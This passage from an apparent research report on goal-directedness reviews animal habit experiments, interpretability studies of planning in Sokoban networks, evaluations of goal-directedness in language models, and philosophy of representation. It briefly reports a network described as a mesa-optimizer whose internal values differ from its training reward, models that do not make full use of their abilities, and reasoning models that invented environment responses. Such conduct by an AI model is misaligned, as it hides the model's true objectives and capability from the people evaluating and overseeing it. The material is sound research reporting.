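Klossek, Russell and Dickinson found a similar effect in young children in 2008, using cartoons as rewards. Touching each of two pictures on a screen played clips from a different cartoon series. After seeing one series repeatedly, children aged two to four preferred the picture that had played the other. In a later experiment, three- and four-year-olds showed this preference if they could choose between the two pictures during training. Children who had seen only one picture at a time touched both equally in the test, although they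 had watched about the same number of clips as the other group. So children can appear to act out of habit after about six minutes of training if they never have a choice during it.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that longer training could also produce habits in adults. People pressed buttons to earn two snacks for either one day or three, then ate one snack until they no longer found it pleasant. In the unrewarded test, people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three kept pressing.

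This result has been difficult to repeat. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people more habitual through extra training. Two were attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment, and the others used tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant or worked for rewards. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues also reported no overall effect of longer training, in an experiment that four laboratories had planned together and registered in advance. Exploratory analyses suggested that the effect of training might depend on how stressed people were, but a pattern found this way needs a new test.

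These failures don't show that people have no habits, because people in a laboratory may pay close attention to what each button does, or the extra training may still be too short. Hardwick and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a habit can prepare a response without carrying it out, which leaves time for a goal-directed response to replace it. They trained people to press a specific key for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. People were more likely to press the old key when they had very little time to respond.

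Failing to respond to devaluation doesn't prove that an action is a habit either. Someone might keep pressing because she thinks the experimenter wants her to, or because she expects to enjoy the snack again later. She would then be pursuing a different outcome from the one the experimenter devalued.

### Hommel's selection criteria

Hommel proposes a mechanism for goal-directed action in GOALIATH ("GOALs guide Intentional Actions THrough criteria"). It builds on the idea that people store actions together with their effects, in what Hommel calls event files. At any moment, a person has several selection criteria, some from drives such as thirst, some from acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and some from short-term aims such as following an experimenter's instructions. The criteria activate event files containing effects that match them. These files compete, and the one that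 matches best determines the action.

For example, suppose a tired student wants something that relieves thirst, keeps her awake and costs nothing. A simple way to picture the competition is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weights that each action satisfies:

| Action | Relieves thirst (3) | Keeps her awake (2) | Costs nothing (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drink tap water | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
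| buy iced coffee | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| go for a walk | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

She buys the coffee, although it fails one of her criteria. If she has just had a drink, the weight for thirst falls to zero, and going for a walk wins by three points to two. (The weights and the adding up are only an illustration, as Hommel describes a competition between event files rather than a calculation like this one.)

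The student's choice is a compromise between separate criteria, so she doesn't need to represent "buy iced coffee" as her goal before she chooses, even if an observer might later describe the coffee as what she was after. Hommel therefore doesn't expect people's actions to be especially coherent or rational. He also warns psychologists against assuming that every goal they see in behaviour exists as a separate item in the agent's head. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described very simple imaginary vehicles that would appear to have aims and preferences, although nothing in them represented a goal. Hommel thinks that people represent more than such vehicles do, based partly on the experiments on expected effects.

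GOALIATH is an outcome-goal account in one important respect, because the system selects an action by comparing the desired outcome with the action's expected effects. If the student learned that the coffee was decaffeinated, its event file would no longer match "keeps her awake", and she would have less reason to buy it. A gate that simply permitted buying coffee when she was tired would still permit the purchase.

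But the criteria need not describe one desired state the way a planner's set *G* does. The system also matches them against effects stored from the past, so it might choose an action that won't have its usual effect in the present situation. And choosing the single action that matches best doesn't chain actions together.

Hommel questions theories that divide action control into separate goal-directed and habitual routes, so his own theory, GOALIATH, needs another way to explain why overtrained rats keep working for food they dislike. Perhaps other criteria, such as familiarity, come to outweigh the food's value.

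Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats began to favour the chain only after they had drunk the solution while thirsty. If they used a criterion based on thirst, it could not simply have been "wet", because that would have matched the stored effect of pulling the chain as soon as they became thirsty, and they would have favoured the chain without further experience. The result fits a criterion of "relieves thirst", which would have had nothing to match until they had drunk the solution while thirsty.

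## Tests for represented goals in trained AI systems

An artificial neural network is easier to examine than a rat because experimenters can read every number inside it and change some of them to see what happens. But the numbers come from training rather than from a programmer and have no labels, so experimenters still have to test whether any of them represent a desired outcome.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system represents a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that a program that solves mazes can make the same moves whether it uses good rules of thumb or runs a systematic search. The paper calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if its workings divide into a goal and a process that pursues the goal.

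### Three ways to learn from reward

A model-free reinforcement learner stores how much reward each action has tended to bring in each state, but not what the action leads to. A model-based learner stores predictions of what its actions lead to, and uses them to work out each action's value when it has to choose. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and the current state as inputs and outputs an action.

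Suppose pressing a lever delivers a pellet worth 10 and pulling a chain delivers sucrose worth 6. After training, an event outside the box lowers the value of pellets to −5.

| Learner | What it has stored | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | press: 10; pull: 6 | press |
| Model-based | press gives pellet; pull gives sucrose; pellet: −5; sucrose: 6 | pull |
| Goal-conditioned | for pellet, press; for sucrose, pull | depends on the goal it receives |

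The model-free learner has to press the lever again before its stored value reflects the change. If each experience moves that value a fifth of the way towards the reward received, one bad pellet lowers the value of pressing from 10 to 7, and a second lowers it to 4.6 before the learner switches to the chain. In a test without food, each press counts as 0, so the value falls to 8, 6.4 and 5.12, and the learner switches after three presses. A learner that still valued pellets would do exactly the same, so outcome devaluation would have no effect.

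Stored action values are therefore close to gates, though they rank the available actions as well as ruling some out. The number 10 doesn't record that the purpose of pressing is to get pellets. The model-based learner has an outcome goal, except that it gives each outcome a value rather than dividing states into desired and undesired ones.

A goal-conditioned policy falls between a system that represents a desired outcome and one that only permits or blocks actions. Changing its goal input from "pellet" to "sucrose" changes its behaviour immediately, but something else has to make that change. The policy also doesn't have to predict anything. It could work like a very large set of gates that permit or block actions, with the goal as one of the conditions.

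*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal-conditioned learner's goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The function compares states with the goal, but training can use it only to calculate rewards, so the trained policy may or may not compare anything with the goal when it acts. Engineers usually choose the goals and functions, but "autotelic" agents generate their own.

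### Planning in a network trained without a model

"Model-free" describes how designers build and train a system, and a network trained this way might still learn to predict the results of its actions. Researchers have looked for this in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Because the player can't pull boxes, one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like propositional STRIPS planning.

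Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve more levels when they have extra time to compute. This suggests planning, though complicated rules of thumb might have the same effect.

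Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. The agent doesn't need a separate model of its environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

They looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer and had 160 parameters, so it could do little problem solving itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board.

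The predicted moves, drawn on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The network builds several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the plans they decoded became better predictions of its later moves.

To check that the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. They then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared this with the effect of random changes of similar size.

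| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

So the plans affect what the agent does. However, these interventions changed the route but not the destination, so they provide less evidence about whether the network represents the outcome the route is meant to achieve.

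In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how another DRC network builds its plans and found that they could read the plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represent future movements. When they erased what these "path channels" had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

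Many of the weights that connect the path channels extend a path by one square in the channel's direction, so they encode how a move changes a position. This is part of an action model, although nobody designed the network to have one. Extending a path backwards from a target also resembles goal regression, because it marks the squares from which a push would bring the box closer. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so another path can form.

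Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning, and that its internal values differ from its training reward. Training penalized every step by 0.1, but activity in the path channels doesn't reflect how long a path is. The network tends to take shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its preference for short paths is a side effect of how it plans, though an observer might have concluded that it was comparing the lengths of different routes.

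The network comes closer to having an outcome goal than its model-free training would suggest. It represents where the targets are and some of each push's effects, and it selects pushes that connect a box to a target. But the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into its weights. A user could give STRIPS a new goal, such as putting the boxes in the corners, but this network has no input for one.

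These results also come from a narrow range of systems. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Researchers don't yet know whether networks in general learn to plan.

### Scoring a policy for goal-directedness

Tracing a mechanism in this much detail takes a lot of work, so a simple score would be useful. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose scoring a policy by how much it resembles policies that are good at earning some reward. They generate some policies that are completely random, some that are nearly optimal for a reward function that gives every transition between states a random reward, and some that are nearly optimal for a "sparse" reward function, in which only some transitions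 matter. The policies for sparse rewards should tend to look further ahead.

A policy's score is the probability of getting it by one of the more goal-directed methods divided by the probability of getting it by a less goal-directed one. Calculating this directly would mean considering every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, Bayes' theorem makes the score

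*G* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

So a policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4, and one that could equally well have come from either method scores 1.

The first test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always choose to stay where it was. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed put, which random policies did more often. The next most useful was how many states the policy could reach.

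They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others learned from only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier learned to tell these versions apart by their internal activity. It also correctly ordered models trained on a different set of problems, from one token (the sparsest) to ten to all.

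In small environments, the score can show that a policy looks like the product of optimization, but not that the policy represents a goal. The table of gates for "predator gone" is an optimal policy for a very sparse reward, given only when the predator leaves. A planner with the goal "predator gone" would choose the same actions, so a classifier whose only input is the policy would have to give both the same score.

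The language-model classifier uses internal activity, but it detects how a model was trained, which may have little to do with goals. For example, a model that learns from one token per sequence gets less training signal, and the classifier might be detecting that. The intermediate result for ten tokens is consistent with the classifier detecting either goals or the amount of training signal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they also argue that neither behavioural tests nor classifiers like this one have a clear way to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it. For instance, someone trying to win a tennis match may or may not be trying to win by a certain margin.

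### What an agent with many goals has to contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned a policy containing enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment.

The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities can't change over time, and the agent must be able to observe the state fully. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always gives the same action for the same history and goal. A goal might be to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be combined into a sequence, or into a choice where achieving either part is enough. The "depth" of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

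The agent also has to be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the estimate recovered from the policy is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For example, if *P* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.1 and the goal depth *n* is 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Increasing *n* to 201 halves this bound. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same bound of 0.105 if it does so for goals of depth 451.

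The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose shaking a tree brings down apples on an unknown fraction of tries. Roughly speaking, the experimenter asks the agent to shake the tree ten times and either get apples at most six times or get them more than six times. The agent's first action must show which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely result, so the experimenter can vary the threshold and estimate the probability of getting apples from the point where the agent's choice switches. More shakes allow a finer estimate, so the error falls with depth.

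The theorem doesn't cover agents that only need to achieve goals with their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained always failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

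A system can model the world without representing a goal. A weather forecasting system, for example, predicts what will happen but has no desired state. Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's policy and the goals the experimenter gives it. Because their theorem takes the goals as inputs, it can't be evidence that the agent has goals of its own.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. Suppose a table lists the right action for every history and every goal up to a large depth. No entry would contain the probability that shaking brings down apples, but an experimenter could work it out from the actions the table lists. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

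The result does rule out a system that is competent at a wide range of long tasks but has no information about what its actions do. If a designer compiles that information into gates, the pattern of when each gate opens still contains it.

### Language models and the goal in the prompt

Language models usually receive their goals in a prompt. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve such a goal. This differs from measuring how well they perform, because a weak model might use its abilities fully and still do poorly.

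In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. With blocks of 9 and 10 cm, a single measurement of each would put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each would reduce that to about 1%.

Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates heights when this is its only task. From the results they simulate the tower it could build if it measured just as carefully here. The score is

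(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model scores 0.75 if its towers average 18 cm, when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 19 cm. In other tasks, the model must divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with distracting text and actions that go wrong at random.

In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities. The models ranked in a similar order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property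 of each model.

The tests date from early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so the individual scores are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting limitation is that the method doesn't show how a model reaches its score. A fixed routine of measuring every block nine times and stacking the two tallest would do well without representing why a tall tower is wanted. A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given a model other aims, such as keeping its answers short, that compete with the one in the prompt.

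Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square, with the whole grid visible as text. The model chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

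Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. They suspect that the model learned associations in training, such as between keys and progress in games, that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override.

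That would be a disposition held in the network, separate from the goal in the prompt, but not necessarily a second goal. "If there is a key, go towards it" could work like the primate's tendency to shake trees when hungry, with nothing in the network representing what the key is for.

The probes decoded a rough map of the grid from inside the model. On average, they located the goal square to within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

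Another probe was designed to decode the model's next moves. Before the model had reasoned in text, the best version got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to decode, but the map and the longer plans were harder to recover.

Finding the goal square's position in the model doesn't show that the model represents reaching that square as desirable. The prompt contains the positions of both the goal square and the walls, and the model could retain them in the same way.

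It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in single layers, at the kind of position the probes had read from, had no effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the positions where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing every layer at the grid positions is similar to showing the model another grid. The evidence that plans affect behaviour is therefore much stronger for the Sokoban networks than for this language model.

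### Changing the goal inside the system

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues for tests based on interventions. These tests are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. The paper applies this idea to simple physical systems and living things as well as to AI.

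A test of whether a Sokoban network stores a goal could change the activity that marks a target's position while leaving the board unchanged. If the network uses that activity as its goal, it should push a box to the false target by a route that suits the new position. Changing the condition on a gate, which only permits or blocks actions, could start or stop a behaviour, but there would be no reason to expect the behaviour to suit a new destination.

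A test of stability would then block the network's route and check whether it takes another one to the same false target. But the network receives the real board as input again before every move, which might restore the real target. If so, the lasting record of the goal is on the board rather than in the network, much as Blockhead's goal was recorded in the stack it copied.

In a similar test for a language model, the experimenter could remove the goal from the prompt partway through a task. They would also have to remove any later text in which the model had repeated the goal, because the model could read it there. If the model still headed for the goal square, its internal activity or weights would have to contain some record of the goal.

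The useless key needs a different test, because the model might go towards it wrongly expecting to need it for a door, which would be a mistake in its action model. If so, telling it clearly that there are no doors should stop the detours. If they continue, the experimenter could also tell it that picking up a key makes the run a failure. If the model still went for the key, while correctly answering questions about what the key does, it would be acting much more like an overtrained rat.

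## Whether a state that switches behaviour on represents an outcome

Hunger has been the main example of a gate so far, but some philosophers think it represents something, such as food or eating. If they are right, even the primate that can only shake trees when it is hungry represents an outcome, and something else must distinguish it from a planner.

### Content from biological function

Papineau bases his argument on teleosemantics, a theory on which what a state represents depends on its biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood is what natural selection favoured hearts for. Applied to an animal with a drive, the argument goes like this:

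1. A drive's function is to make the animal do things that are good for getting a specific outcome, O. Hunger's function is to get food.
2. So the drive represents O.
3. The animal is disposed to do B in circumstances C when the drive is active, because its ancestors got O by doing B in C.
4. This disposition serves its function only if doing B in C really does lead to O.
5. So the disposition represents the fact that B in C leads to O.

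Even a fish meets these conditions if it feeds only when hungry. The argument is the same when the disposition comes from the animal's own experience of reward instead of its ancestors' experience.

This means the primate represents more than a gate, by definition, can. Its hunger is about food, and its tendency to shake trees carries the information that shaking trees gets food. If a disease leaves all the trees bare, the primate will keep shaking them, and its tendency will misrepresent what shaking does.

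But in the gated primate, the information that shaking brings down apples can only lead to shaking. Suppose the primate's infant is asleep under the tree. A primate that could use the information in other ways would have a reason to leave the tree alone, because falling apples could hurt the infant.

Dispositions do combine to some extent. Papineau gives the example of a dog that approaches food when it is hungry. After hearing a bell before each meal, it approaches when the bell rings, though it has never been rewarded for doing so. He describes the dog as inferring that "approaching when the bell rings leads to eating" from "bells are followed by food" and "approaching food leads to eating". But the dog has only replaced one triggering condition with another, which isn't the chaining that the threatened primate needs.

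Papineau also credits the primate with more information than his argument supports. He says it has the information that shaking produces apples, but steps 3 to 5 strictly support only "shaking leads to food", since food is what hunger is for. To connect this with throwing, the primate would also need to represent the food as something it can throw.

Content of this kind doesn't always help to predict behaviour either. A second population of primates might also shake trees when hungry, but have ancestors that benefited because the noise frightened rivals away from food on the ground. The two populations could have identical brains and behave identically in every situation, but on Papineau's account their dispositions would still represent different facts because their histories differ.

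### The objection that the content is only procedural

An obvious response is that the primate knows how to get food without representing that shaking gets it. On this view, the information is procedural rather than declarative, because it exists only as a disposition to behave and not as anything like a sentence.

Papineau doesn't treat this distinction as very important. A disposition must have some physical basis, since something in the brain has to differ between animals that have it and animals that don't. When an animal has a drive for outcome O and perceives condition C, this physical feature combines with the drive and the perception to produce behaviour B, just as a sentence-like representation of "B in C leads to O" would.

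This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a disposition is too insubstantial to carry information, but it doesn't show that the disposition can do everything a sentence-like representation can. The sentence-like representation could also lead the primate to avoid shaking, to shake for a new reason, or to stop when it learned that the trees were bare. So the procedural objection can be restated without mentioning sentences, as the claim that the disposition plays one of the roles of a premise and a planner needs the others.

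### Purposes that nothing represents

The philosopher Ruth Millikan also explains representation by biological function, but she is more cautious about inferring content from function. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, she distinguishes the purpose a behaviour has from a purpose the animal represents. Blinking has the purpose of keeping sand out of the eye, but neither the eye nor the animal has to represent this purpose. The same is true of learned behaviour. If someone's smile rewards you for blinking, your blinking may acquire the purpose of making them smile without your thinking of this purpose, even unconsciously.

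Biological purpose still matters for describing what an animal does. Millikan imagines a mouse running across her kitchen away from a cat, and also towards a broom and towards London. Whatever is in the mouse's mind, only "away from the cat" describes its behaviour properly, because running away from predators helped its ancestors survive.

Millikan holds that an animal represents a purpose only if it has an inner model that it uses to achieve that purpose. Variations in the model must correspond to variations in what the model is about, just as rotating a honeybee's dance changes the direction it indicates. The dancing bee makes a map of where the nectar is, and the watching bees use the map to get there. If one animal contained the map and the mechanisms that make and use it, that animal would have a primitive kind of thought.

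It isn't clear whether hunger meets this standard. A hunger that varies with how much energy the body has left corresponds to the animal's present condition. To represent food as an outcome, it would also have to guide the animal towards food in the right way. A hunger that only switches tree-shaking on or off seems more like the blink.

### Describing and directing at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes a type of state that might fit simple drives better. In an example she takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a shopping list is directive, so if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. An inventory of the same groceries is descriptive, so if it doesn't match, the mistake is in the inventory. Millikan thinks that some representations are both at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories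 that faces both ways.

One example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. Its descriptive content is roughly "here's food now", and its directive content is roughly "come here now and eat". The chicks come in direct response to the call, and where they go depends on where the hen has found food. They presumably don't first form a belief that there is food, recall that they want to eat, and work out what to do.

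A pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than a belief combined with a desire. An animal needs some capacity for practical inference to benefit from a pure description or a pure goal, because it can use each only by combining it with the other. For the same reason, Millikan considers it more advanced to represent goals that one doesn't yet know how to act on. A planner has to represent such goals, because it holds a goal while it looks for a way to achieve it.

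Millikan thinks people also have states that both describe and direct. An intention may be one, since it directs a person to do something and also represents what they will do, so that they can plan around it. This fits Bratman's theory, in which an agent's intentions rule out incompatible options. An intention differs from the hen's call because it describes the same thing it directs.

Hunger could be a pushmi-pullyu state with the descriptive content "energy is low" and the directive content "feed". One test is whether the animal can use one without the other. If a hungry primate with no food in sight decided against a long journey because it was low on energy, it would be using the descriptive content on its own. That would suggest that it has two representations joined together rather than a single one.

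### Whether every representation faces both ways

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's account makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. On the standard version of teleosemantics, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. The splash represents danger because hiding was useful to beavers only when there was danger.

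Artiga argues that if the pushmi-pullyu account is right, every representation is both descriptive and directive. Every representation has a consumer, whose function is to produce certain effects. These effects normally succeed because some state of affairs obtains, so the representation describes that state of affairs. The representation also has the function of making the consumer produce those effects, which the pushmi-pullyu account holds is enough to make it directive.

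This follows from the definition of a representation, so it is true of every possible representation, not just those that exist. It would mean that there are no pure beliefs or pure desires. That is awkward for the account, whose main attraction was that it seemed to explain where pure desires and commands come from. Artiga points out that a simpler account, on which basic representations only describe, would do no worse.

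The most natural defence uses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between coupled and decoupled representations. A coupled representation is tightly linked to a response. For example, a red-backed salamander forages less when it detects the odour of a garter snake. A decoupled representation, such as a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, can contribute to many actions. Perhaps only coupled representations specify what the animal should do.

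In reply, Artiga imagines beavers that respond to a splash in various ways. Some hide, some guard the burrow, some attack the predator, and some stop to consider what to do. The splash still represents danger, because danger made all these responses useful. But this reasoning only works if there is a definite set of responses that the splash has the function of producing. So the splash does have directive content, although it covers a whole set of responses.

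He replies similarly to the suggestion that only "basic" representations are pushmi-pullyus. Teleosemantics treats simple and complex representations as a continuum, so its defenders would have to find an objective property that divides them and also explains why their contents differ. Millikan also counts some quite sophisticated human thoughts as pushmi-pullyus, which makes the suggestion harder to defend.

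Artiga doesn't say which part of the theory to give up. One answer is that the case for pushmi-pullyu states never depended on Millikan's theory of content. Simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without making inferences, and a state that describes the surroundings and directs behaviour at once helps explain how. On this view, if her theory leaves no room for pure beliefs and desires, the theory is at fault. But this answer gives pushmi-pullyu states little or no role in explaining human thought or the signals of complex animals, and it treats a state that takes no part in inference as a borderline case of representation at best.

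The objection may also be less damaging to the idea of an outcome goal than it first appears. A belief about an umbrella has the function of producing different responses depending on what the person wants, which might be to stay dry or to find out whether a friend returned the umbrella. If the belief directs her at all, it directs her to do whatever suits her aims, which isn't a specific outcome she could plan for.

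### Drives, preferences and what they cost

Sterelny also distinguishes drives from preferences. A drive is an internal signal, such as thirst, that prompts suitable behaviour, whereas a preference represents the state of the world that the animal acts to bring about. In this report's terms, drives are close to gates and preferences to outcome goals.

He also gives a reason why drives might serve an animal well. Predators and prey deceive one another, so signals from outside the body are often misleading. Signals from inside should usually be reliable because the parts of one body share the same interests. An animal that eats when it gets a hunger signal would therefore seldom be wrong about its needs.

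Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, thinks this is too optimistic. Genes within one individual can have conflicting interests, and a large animal is home to other organisms that might benefit from manipulating its signals. Even when nothing manipulates them, signals can be hard to interpret. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Temperature receptors are spread very unevenly across the body. On the human face, cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. Something has to combine these signals before the animal can tell whether it needs to warm up.

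The animal then has to decide what to do about its needs. Actions use up energy, water and time, and can expose the animal to predators. They also bring benefits as different as food, rest and mates. Spurrett argues that an animal can handle these trade-offs more efficiently if it represents how valuable its options are. He calls these representations preferences. They can be about states, actions, or actions in particular states, and they don't have to be conscious. He thinks many animals have them, including some insects.

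Suppose a hungry primate can shake a tree for food worth 6, minus 2 for effort, or dig for food worth 3, minus 1 for effort. Shaking is better, with a net value of 4 against 2. If a predator is close enough to hear the tree, the danger might subtract another 5, which lowers the value of shaking to −1 and makes digging better. A gated primate with the fixed order "shake before digging" would still shake, unless another gate blocked shaking near predators. It would need further gates for every other drawback that might change the order.

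Preferences are most useful when the environment varies in ways that matter to the animal, and when it has many possible behaviours that differ in the resources they use and the benefits they bring. A creature with only a few behaviours may gain little from having preferences, and producing and comparing values uses resources. Spurrett doesn't think any organism represents the value of everything it could do, or represents values with complete consistency. An animal might have detailed preferences about what to eat but switch between eating and other activities without comparing their values.

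Preferences in Spurrett's sense require less than preferences in Sterelny's. The primate attaches the value of 4 to shaking, and it could store that value without any record of what shaking leads to, like the model-free learners described earlier. Spurrett's argument explains why an animal might represent how good its actions are, but not whether it should also represent the outcomes that make them good.

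### Whether hunger is a desire

According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple theory of desire, to desire something is just to be disposed to act. Someone who desires tea is disposed to get some tea. Whether the gated primate desires food on this theory depends on how broad the disposition has to be. The primate is disposed to shake trees when hungry, which gets it food, but it isn't disposed to do whatever would get food.

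Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives. He argues from the incentive learning experiments that if thirst were itself a desire for the drink, the rats shouldn't have needed to try it while thirsty before they favoured the action that produced it. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, interprets Butlin as saying that hunger acts less directly than a desire, by changing what the animal finds rewarding.

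If so, hunger too could influence tree-shaking without being a gate that directly permits or blocks it. Hunger could make apples more rewarding when the primate eats them, and the primate would learn from this what apples are worth when it is hungry. A separate desire for apples could then control the shaking. The rat experiments also suggest that hunger acts directly on some behaviours, so one drive may work in both ways.

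Matthen argues that hunger is a desire to eat. He considers three situations. In the first, a man notices that he is hungry and eats. In the second, he is so absorbed in a difficult paper that he doesn't notice his hunger, and it has no effect. In the third, he notices it but is due at a PhD examination, so he puts off eating. Matthen concludes that hunger works by giving the man a reason to eat, which he can weigh against other reasons. A compulsion or an automatic habit wouldn't need his attention and might make him eat despite the examination.

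These situations are better evidence about people than about simpler animals. A gate could produce much the same pattern, since an open gate doesn't make the animal act. Matthen says a dog shows the same pattern, because it won't eat if it is distracted or has been trained to wait for a signal. But training could have given the dog another gate, which opens when it hears the signal.

Matthen also uses a definition adapted from the philosopher Tim Schroeder, under which a desire for an outcome is a state that rewards actions leading to it. If a hungry traveller turns down an obscure street and finds delicious food, she becomes more likely to take that street when she is hungry in that city. This is good evidence that hunger affects learning, but it isn't evidence that she represents the food when she chooses the street, because a stimulus-response learner whose responses are triggered partly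 by hunger would change in the same way.

Schroeder and Matthen also disagree about which outcome hunger is for. Schroeder thinks hunger derives from a standing desire to keep the body's energy stable, which he attributes to the hypothalamus, a region of the brain. Matthen objects that an animal would then find the return to a stable energy level rewarding, and not the food. Yet food and sweets seem rewarding straight away, before the body has had time to absorb them. And Matthen's dog doesn't need to know anything about energy to eat what is in its bowl.

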